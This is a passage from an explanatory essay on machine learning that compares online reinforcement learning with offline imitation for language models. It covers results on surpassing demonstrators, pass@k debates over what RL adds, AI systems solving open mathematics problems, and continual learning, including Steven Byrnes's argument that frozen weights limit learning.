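With filtered imitation, however, where the model only copied the better answer in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as the online method. The order of the data seems to matter more for methods that also make the worse answer less likely. Tang and colleagues conclude that practice on the model's own answers is fundamentally important, but their experiments don't show where the benefit comes from.

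### Why practice should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same policy. In the usual model of preferences, each answer has a reward r, and

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If people prefer summary 1 in 75% of comparisons, training the reward model makes r₁ − r₂ = ln 3. RL then trains a policy to maximize reward plus a bonus for variety. The best such policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so it writes summary 1 three times as often as summary 2. An offline method can replace the rewards with the policy's log-probabilities and fit them to the same comparisons, which gives the same three-to-one ratio.

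The general theorem holds for any amount of data if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution in each case. A second theorem covers the common case in which training also keeps the policy close to a reference model. It assumes that the network can represent the ideal policies.

A third theorem concerns SPIN, which trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers. For a simple version of SPIN, the average update is identical to that of SFT, because the part that comes from the model's own answers is zero on average, as it is when every attempt has a weight of 1.

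Information theory leads to the same objection. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. When it grades a new answer, nobody has expressed a new preference, so generating more answers creates no new information about what people want.

The usual argument for practice is that a learner can experience its mistakes and learn to recover from them, as in DAgger. Swamy and colleagues point out that this doesn't obviously apply to language models, because they can only add tokens. A model that writes a summary straight out can't delete a false statement once it has written it. Practice can teach recovery only if the model has some way to backtrack, as when a coding agent reverts an edit or a thinking model abandons a line of reasoning before it gives its final answer.

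### Verifiers that are easier to learn than answers

Despite these theorems, online training also outperformed offline training in the team's own experiments. The team trained Pythia models, which are small open language models, to summarize online posts. Both methods used the same human comparisons, starting model and optimizer. Online training even improved models that had already finished offline training, without any new human judgements.

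Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations:

- *The model's own answers are valuable in themselves.* This doesn't explain how, since the grades come from the old data.
- *Online training keeps the model closer to its starting point.* Both methods used the same penalty for moving away, and the gap remained.
- *Extra answers make the best policy easier to find, even if they are redundant.* Filling in more squares can make a Sudoku easier in this way. But training on nearly three times as many prompts barely improved the results.
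- *Reward models can use a wider range of data.* Online training still helped when all the data came from a single model.
- *Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers.* They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, which this explanation doesn't account for.
- *A verifier is easier to learn than a generator.* None of the experiments contradicted this.

The last explanation relies on a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing a route from any starting point requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

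If the rule for recognizing good answers is simple, a network can learn it from relatively few comparisons. RL then searches only for policies that are optimal under a simple rule. Offline training has to search all policies, including many that fit the data but aren't optimal under any simple rule. Under the theorems, both methods could find the same policy, but with limited data a good one is easier to identify with online RL.

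If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. In one of two tests of this prediction, the researchers had the model write summaries of only two words, which makes writing much easier. Online training raised the share of comparisons the model won by at most about one percentage point.

In the other, the reward measured how much of a human reference summary appeared in the model's summary. A verifier would have to know the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training did not improve the results here, although further offline training helped slightly.

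Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that recognizing a good summary is relatively simple.

I find this explanation plausible, but it has passed only a few tests, mostly on one task and with small models. It also does not easily explain the results with shuffled data in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Those data included the preference model's grades, so a simple verifier had already judged the answers. If the verifier's judgments were the whole benefit, offline training should have gained more from those data. Using answers from a recent policy probably matters too, at least for some training methods.

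### When a test result is new information

The argument that practice creates no information applies when the grades come from a model trained on existing data, but not when the agent acts and something outside it responds. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction and say online RL has a clear advantage when it has access to the true reward.

Suppose a coding agent has to determine whether a server accepts an empty date, and the documentation doesn't cover this. A reward model can only predict the answer from what it has learned about other servers. A test run shows whether this server accepts an empty date, and that result was in neither the training data nor the agent's weights.

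The more predictable a result is, the less information it provides on average. A pass or fail provides one bit if both are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average if the agent passes 1% of the time. If all attempts at a task get the same grade, GRPO has no differences to learn from. A detailed error message can contain much more information than a grade, but a method that uses only the final score will lose most of it.

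A test can also be useful without providing new information in the strict sense. The rules of arithmetic already determine whether a calculation is right, so someone with unlimited time could check it without help. But a model has limited time, and a reliable checker saves it that work.

External grades also help most when they cover attempts the agent itself is likely to make. The passive agents in the Atari experiment had plenty of genuine scores, but few for the actions they wrongly preferred. Similarly, a log of 10,000 tested repairs may contain far more information than 100 tests of the agent's own work and still include none of the mistakes the agent tends to make.

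## Doing better than the demonstrators

If the best repair for a bug is one that no programmer has tried, an agent that copies programmers perfectly will never choose it. This is an example of the *ceiling argument* against imitation, which is that a perfect imitator performs only as well as its demonstrators. An agent can learn that something they never did is better only from the results of actions.

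Part of the argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the training data, and expert i earns an average reward of Rᵢ. A perfect imitator reproduces the mixture of their choices, so its average reward is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the imitator can't beat the best expert. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence*, then show how an imitator can get past this limit without receiving a reward.

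### Averaging out other people's mistakes

An imitator can do better than its demonstrators by favouring its most probable action instead of drawing at random from its predictions. Language models have a setting for this called *temperature*. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at a temperature near 0 the imitator almost always chooses the most probable action.

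Suppose programmers choose the right repair 60% of the time and each of four wrong repairs 10% of the time. At temperature 1, the imitator is also right 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it is right 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 90% of the time, and near 0 it is nearly always right. Lowering the temperature is like taking a majority vote among the programmers, and the right repair wins because their mistakes are spread across four wrong repairs. If 60% of the programmers had shared the same misconception, the imitator would be wrong nearly every time at a temperature near 0.

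The experts can also have different strengths. Suppose two kinds of bug are equally common, and each has ten possible repairs. One expert always repairs the first kind correctly and guesses on the second, while the other does the reverse. Each is right 55% of the time overall. In the mixture of their choices, the right repair has a probability of 55% for both kinds of bug, and each wrong one has 5%. At a low temperature, the imitator is therefore right almost every time.

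Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, with a different limit on players' ratings for each model. The training text included the moves and result of each game, but not the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. The first model was therefore rated more than 400 points above the best player it had learned from. Much of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

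The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. A likely reason is that better players make less varied choices, a pattern the team confirmed in positions that came up often. Random blunders may explain most of the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not fully explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a similar effect with facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

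Voting fails when people share a misconception, but an imitator can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Most text about contract law comes from lawyers, so a model that imitates it will mostly imitate lawyers. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model could answer questions that none of its sources could. If one person knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born, a model that has learned both facts could say where the film's director was born.

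So a model trained by imitation can outperform the best individual demonstrator. But averaging can't select a move that nobody makes, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A model might still work out an untried repair from what it has learned about programs, but it would then need a test or a proof to check whether the repair works.

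### Go without human games

The best-known systems to outperform their demonstrators play the board game Go. To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then trained it further with RL in games against earlier versions of itself. The resulting network won most of its games against the original imitator, so it had learned something from wins and losses that it had not learned from the human games.

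AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games. It predicted the moves of human professionals less accurately than a network trained to imitate them, yet it played better. How accurately a system imitates people is therefore a poor measure of its skill once it is better than they are, because some of its "wrong" predictions are presumably better moves.

Go suits this kind of training unusually well because the rules determine who has won, a program can play millions of games against itself, and a lost game does no harm. Both systems also searched through possible continuations during play, so their strength did not come only from the networks' first choices.

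### Having ideas and recognising good ones

In a talk in 2026, Sutton offered a more general version of the ceiling argument. As The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports, he divides discovery into three steps:

- *Variation*: produce different options.
- *Evaluation*: test them.
- *Selective retention*: keep the ones that work and build on them.

Sutton finds these steps in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and RL. A model that only imitates can produce variation, because it writes something different each time it is asked. Sutton thinks it mainly lacks evaluation. It may come up with a good new idea, but the idea is lost unless something identifies it as good.

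An agent can succeed in far fewer attempts if it tests each change and keeps the ones that work. Suppose a program needs ten separate changes to become fast enough, and an agent proposes the right version of each change 10% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right at once is one in ten billion. If a speed test can confirm each change separately and the agent keeps the successful ones, it needs about 100 attempts on average.

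Sutton is criticizing "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output as it runs. He credits several other systems with true creativity and discovery, including AlphaGo, AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), AlphaProof (which works on mathematical proofs) and Claude Code. All of them have some form of evaluation, such as the result of a game, a formal check of a proof or a program's tests.

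Claude Code is important on that list because a language model writes its code. A text model can evidently supply the variation in a system that makes discoveries, and it may be very good at this because it has learned from people which ideas are worth trying. The evaluator can be a separate program, and the model may not need more training. If a model has a 1% chance of writing a working repair, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a reliable test suite can pick it out. Models can also do some of the evaluation themselves, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

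Sutton's argument therefore limits what an imitator can discover alone. It says much less about a system with an imitator inside it.

### New abilities or better odds?

If a model can already write a working repair once in 100 attempts, and RL raises that to once in two, has the model learned anything new? Researchers have argued about this since 2025. Their main measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

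pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure indicates whether the model can solve the problem at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two bugs:

| | Repairs bug A | Repairs bug B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 99% | 0% | 49.5% | 50% |

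RL has nearly doubled the model's accuracy here, but the model can no longer repair bug B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

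Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it had solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its original version, however many attempts both were given. This is the opposite of what the ceiling argument suggests, although R1 had acquired much of its own skill through RL.

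### A few different words

A newer experiment confirms the pattern and examines more closely what RL changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on 120 competition problems. They also built a hybrid in which the original model writes the solution, but the RL model chooses the next token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differ. Those tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

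| Attempts per problem | Original model | After RL | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

A small share of the RL model's choices recovered about nine tenths of its gain in single attempts. With 256 attempts, the RL model no longer had an advantage over the original, but the hybrid solved more problems than the RL model. The hybrid's lead over the original with 256 attempts could be due to chance. RL had apparently taught the model some useful choices whose value its own pass@256 did not reflect. The hybrid needs both models at every step, so it is a way to study RL and not a practical replacement for it.

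Those choices are hard to reproduce with a simple rule. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the RL model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. The RL model also wrote "Wait" much more often, but forcing the original to write it at places chosen by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5%. Tsui had found that "Wait" greatly improved self-correction when placed directly after a known error. RL may partly teach a model *when* to reconsider, although three quarters of the changed tokens in a sample of successful solutions were ordinary words.

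### Why rare solutions disappear

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) points out that an ideal version of RL, with access to the full range of a model's possible answers, would make correct solutions more likely however rare they were. But actual training makes only a few attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time, leaving GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare solution can vanish before training has reinforced it.

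This explanation suggests keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems where it rarely succeeds. Zhou tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, and it improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k at large k over ordinary GRPO.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, add that most training can't raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't raise its pass@256 there. It can also reduce the variety of the model's answers, which harms performance on other problems.

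In one of the runs, validation accuracy stopped improving after about 5 of the 20 passes through the training problems. On two harder tests, the remaining 15 passes raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Despite the overall decline, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though a larger number stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Their version of RL penalised wrong answers, so the model could presumably learn from a group of failures by making those answers less likely.

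A model that fails at a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 0.1%, there is a 77% chance that all 256 attempts will fail. A solution that first appears after RL could therefore be one that the model could already produce and that RL made more likely. This makes it very hard to prove that any solution is new.

### Longer training, new combinations and a little help

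Yue and colleagues studied RL as developers practised it in early 2025 and left open whether much more RL would change the result. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged RL does expand the range of problems a model can solve.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides some support for this. It describes models whose success rate stayed low for a long time during training and then rose abruptly. This happened with two families of models, on programming puzzles and on simulations of bouncing balls. Anyone who had stopped training during the plateau would have concluded that RL could not teach the task. Training for too long was also a risk, because one run eventually collapsed.

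*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds evidence for both sides. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. The original model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. A short run of RL mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

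RL may be better at combining skills than at creating them. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that models trained with RL could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. But in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practising basic skills helped little with harder tasks that also required a skill the model had never practised.

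A few demonstrations can help a model solve problems it otherwise rarely or never solves, which gives RL successes to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

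Agents that use tools may also benefit more from RL than models that answer from memory. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Such a question might ask for the nationality of a film's director. Within 64 attempts, the original model solved 77 questions, the SFT version solved 73 and the RL version solved 81.

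The RL agent did better than the original only with repeated attempts and slightly worse with a single attempt, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. But the evidence is thin, since the RL agent gained five questions and lost one. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with SFT is more convincing, because RL solved nine questions that SFT did not, while the reverse happened only once. SFT also made the agent's searches much less varied, with about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the original and 46 for RL.

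Zhai and colleagues say that RL "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do, but they also describe RL as shifting probability towards strategies the original agent already had. Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues note that even typing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given enough attempts. How likely an agent is to produce a solution therefore matters, as well as whether it can produce one at all.

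This is especially important for long tasks. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, and a model that cannot recover from errors gets each step right half the time. It will complete the repair about once in a million runs. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed in 36% of runs. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already perform, but the original model would not have completed the repair in any realistic number of attempts.

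The pass@k results are good evidence that short RL on mathematics problems mainly makes a model more likely to solve problems it could already solve, but weaker evidence that RL has a fixed limit. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the current consensus as a middle position, in which RL makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

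### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics directly test whether AI systems can do better than their demonstrators, because there is no human solution to copy. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved dozens of open problems, alone or with people. On November 20, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

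The largest single release came from OpenAI on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. The program Lean has checked complete proofs for 42%.

Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

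Some of the new proofs reuse human ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as different as they could be. He calls those solutions "deeply creative". This reuse resembles the combination of different people's knowledge that Abreu and colleagues describe, though at a far higher level. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also sees clever new ideas in the papers, and he expects that once mathematicians understand these ideas, they will be able to do all sorts of new things with them.

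These results show that a system that starts by imitating human text can go beyond what people have written down. They do not show that imitation alone could have done it, because the systems that produced them also used RL and checking. A model can also test an argument as it writes, abandon it and try another, which gives it Sutton's variation, evaluation and retention within a single run.

OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its results, so outsiders can't tell how much each ingredient contributed. A useful experiment would be to give the same 4,000 problems to the model as it was before RL, with the same computing budget and proof checks. If it solved far fewer, giving it more attempts could show whether RL had mainly saved time.

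Mathematics is also a favourable case. Logic determines whether a proof is valid, and a program can check a formal proof without anyone acting in the outside world. A coding agent with thorough tests has a similar advantage. But an agent testing whether a new teaching method helps children to read has to try it with children and wait for the results.

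## Continuing to learn after training

Some results arrive only after a model's training ends. Suppose a company has built its own caching tool that doesn't appear in the training data. Tests fail until someone clears the cache, and the error message points to the wrong file. On Monday, our coding agent takes 60 turns to find this out. On Friday, it meets the same bug in a new session.

Monday's discovery could help on Friday in several ways:

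- *In-context learning* is a change in behaviour that comes from what the model reads in its context, while its weights stay fixed. It helps for the rest of Monday's session. Friday's session starts with an empty context, so the agent needs another 60 turns.
- *External memory* is information that the software saves and later puts back into the context. On Monday the agent writes a note about clearing the cache, and on Friday it reads the note.
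- A *weight update* trains the model on Monday's session. If it works, the agent clears the cache on Friday without looking anything up.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how agents improve with experience, describes all of these with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the agent's software keeps outside them, and e for the new experience. U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. When the weights are frozen, only s can change, and most deployed agents rely on changes to s to carry anything from one session to the next.

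If Friday's bug has the same cause as Monday's but a different error message, the software may not find the right note. If Monday's note is wrong, the agent may follow it anyway. Sutton would not call using notes learning, because in his 2025 interview he required experience to change the weights. But notes that improve later work do count as continual learning in the sense of lasting improvement during use.

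### How much agents improve with frozen weights

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 20 new text games whose rules the agent has to discover. Nothing the agent knows from pretraining reveals the rules, many of which are deliberately odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The agent plays each game five or ten times.

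The table shows how much the average score rose from the first two or three attempts to the last two or three, in points on a normalized scale.

| What carries over between attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Lessons written after each attempt (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| Reasoning advice from successes and failures (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 |
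| An evolving prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| Procedures taken only from successes (Agent Workflow Memory) | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| Whatever the agent keeps while using OpenCode | +17.1 | +21.3 |

The agents did not improve without memory, so practice alone does not explain the gains. Saving only successes worked badly with both models. OpenCode, a coding program with access to files and a command line, did best, perhaps because the agent could decide when to look at old results or run a calculation.

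Summaries sometimes did harm. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, after one combination failed, EvoTest added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. A complete record would have shown that the agent had never tried the others.

The best agent improved about as much as the best students did. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and Li and colleagues selected the student with the highest peak score in each. These students' peak scores averaged 84.3, and their scores rose by 21.6 points over the attempts. Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, had an average peak of 81.8 and a rise of 27.1 points. Selecting the best student afterwards favours the students in this comparison. Students changed their approach between attempts more often than agents did. After a bad attempt, the top three students in each game set a new personal record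 on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

A new bug may not look like an earlier one, so the team also changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts while keeping the rules. With these changes, Claude Opus 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.1 points to 3.5, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Weaker agents sometimes remembered which choice had worked but not why, so they might pick the third item on a menu again after the menu had changed.

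*Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work. It has 120 sequences of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to receive the next. Later assignments build on knowledge from earlier ones. The best system, again Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences.

It is hard to tell from these figures how much the system learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of the sequences, because each failure ends a sequence. The system may have learned nothing, or just enough to keep up with harder assignments. Feedback and a second try at the same assignment raised the typical system's result by 5.3 points, but this gain measures revision, not lasting improvement.

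Comparing agents with and without their saved experience would be more informative. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies something close to this in machine-learning research. An agent works through a series of projects, and the benchmark measures how experience saved from earlier projects affects the agent's starting point, experiments and final result in later ones.

Notes will probably become more useful as models improve. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory and better use of long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Writing a good note is also much like summarizing a full context so that work can continue, which leading developers already train models to do.

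### Byrnes's argument that learning can't be copied

All these tests are short. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that notes and long contexts can't replace the learning that people do over years. In his view, no set of notes would make a 15-year-old a world expert without 20 years of learning, and no context would make GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, as capable as GPT-5. He distinguishes keeping track of *information* from building *knowledge*, which includes new concepts and ways of thinking.

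His main claim is that a model can't learn to do this by imitation. He illustrates it with a deep Q network, an RL system that learns to play Atari games:

1. The Q network starts with random weights and plays Breakout. It updates its weights a million times and becomes a good player.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, trains to predict the Q network's moves from the record of this whole process.
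3. Someone freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play.
4. The real Q network would go on updating its weights and might discover strategies that appear nowhere in the record. To match it, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those further updates using only its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context.

Byrnes thinks the last step is impossible in practice. Each update depends on the ones before it, so the only practical way to find out the result of a million updates is to carry them out. But a system that does this is running the learning algorithm itself rather than just imitating it.

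He accepts that an ideal imitator could do it, such as *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and needs unlimited computing power. Given enough of the record, it would find the program that produced the moves, including the rule for updating the weights, and could run it forward. Training a transformer, by contrast, searches only through what a transformer of that size can compute. The best match may predict the recorded moves well without containing anything like the Q network's learning rule.

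By the same reasoning, a language model may be good at imitating a person both before and after they spend a month studying mathematics, but not at imitating the learning itself in a way that would carry over to a new field.

Byrnes also imagines putting a textbook on an entirely new science, with concepts unlike anything in the training data, into a language model's context. He is confident that the model could not understand, criticize and extend that science without changes to its weights. One could test this by training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context. If the model could solve the usual kinds of problems but never use the ideas anywhere new, that would support his claim. The experiment would take a lot of work, because linear algebra turns up throughout physics, statistics and programming.

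### How much learning fits into activations?

There is good evidence that activations can partly replace weight updates. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and co-workers showed how a transformer can imitate a step of gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, without changing its own weights.

Suppose the context contains two examples, in which x = 1 goes with y = 2 and x = 2 goes with y = 4, and the task is to predict y when x = 3. A learner that predicts y = w × x, starts at w = 0 and takes one step of size 0.2 arrives at

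w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and so predicts 6. The same prediction can be written without w:

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

The result of the update is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how its example's x compares with the new x. A transformer's attention layers compute sums of this type, so a simplified layer can produce the same result without changing any of the model's weights.

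Each additional step takes roughly one more layer, so a network with 100 layers might imitate about 100 successive updates as it reads its context, far short of a million. Byrnes cites this work and accepts that future models might reproduce what a group of geniuses could learn in a minute, but not what they could learn in a century.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay raised several objections. One is that a language model can perform more successive steps than a single pass through its layers allows. It can write down an intermediate result, read it and continue, so the number of steps grows with the length of the text. Byrnes had already dismissed this objection in a footnote, writing that 10,000 passes with written reasoning wouldn't change his argument.

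The objection is stronger than he allows, but exact imitation would indeed be hopeless. Copying a million updates to a network with a million weights would mean writing a trillion numbers, which at 100 a second would take more than 300 years. A model could do better only if what the network learns has a much shorter description. One sentence is enough for the caching bug, but nobody knows whether what is learned over 20 years in a profession has a much shorter description too.

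Another objection is that activations could do the job of weights. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. If the state held a billion numbers, it could store the weights of another network and change them a little at every step. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, but he doubts that training would ever produce such a network. He also expects that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the learning algorithm directly.

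RL might also select for learning within a context. In a run that lasts for days, an agent that learns something early and uses it later will earn more reward, so training on longer runs should favour agents that do this. But Byrnes makes the broader claim that no kind of training can teach a frozen network to reproduce long-term learning. If he is right, the limit comes from frozen weights, not imitation, and a model trained entirely by RL would have it too.

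One participant pointed out that a similar argument ten years ago would have ruled out what models now do in an eight-hour programming task, such as finding their way around an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that this is not really learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining familiar ideas. That may be true, but the claim is hard to test if every success counts as recombination.

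AI systems solved several open problems in autumn 2026, and the models presumably found the new ideas in some of the proofs with fixed weights. This makes the claim look weaker than it did in March. But the average OpenAI result took only a few hours of computing, so these results don't test Byrnes's argument, which is about whole fields that build on their own discoveries for years.

He doesn't claim to show that language models are unintelligent or can't lead to superintelligence, and his argument isn't about how much of today's leading models' ability comes from imitation. By his standard, a system that regularly trained on its own experience would be a real continual learner, even if it didn't work well. He expects someone to invent a good one eventually.

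### A transformer trained on learning histories

An experiment from DeepMind seems to contradict Byrnes directly. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to copy the process of learning:

1. They ran an RL algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones.
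2. They trained a transformer to predict each action from the preceding history, which covered several attempts at the task.
3. They froze the transformer and gave it new tasks.

In one set of tasks, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. It receives its position as input and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. In this and every other environment, the frozen transformer searched at first and then improved from one attempt to the next. It usually needed fewer attempts than the original algorithm, although the original reached slightly higher scores in the end.

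A transformer trained only on expert runs mostly failed to learn. One trained on histories of improving attempts became nearly optimal only when its context covered two to four attempts, because a shorter context did not show that later attempts were better than earlier ones.

In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door. The transformer did almost perfectly on combinations that were mostly new.

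So imitation can teach a network to improve through trial and error, but the transformer may have learned a much simpler rule than RL. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* points out that the dark-room tasks differ only in where the goal is. One rewarded attempt reveals the location, so the transformer could do well by wandering around until it gets a reward, then going back to the same place in later attempts.

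This would also explain why expert runs were not enough. An expert always reaches the goal, so its runs never show what to do after an attempt that earns no reward. A transformer trained on them might keep returning to the same place.

One test reversed the usual pattern of rewards. During training, the odd-numbered levers had nearly always given the highest rewards, but the transformer still did well when the even-numbered levers gave the highest rewards, so it had learned more than a preference for odd numbers. But a rule such as continuing to pull levers that give high rewards would also pass this test.

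Byrnes distinguishes between learning a task from a teacher and learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to find a monster's weak point in a video game, you may beat the monster in two, but that doesn't mean you have become better at finding weak points. Discussing a later paper of the same kind, he proposed testing for the ability to learn by cutting off the training histories while the teacher is still improving. If the imitator then discovered better strategies than any it had seen, it would have learned some of the teacher's ability to learn. He knows of no paper that reports such a result.

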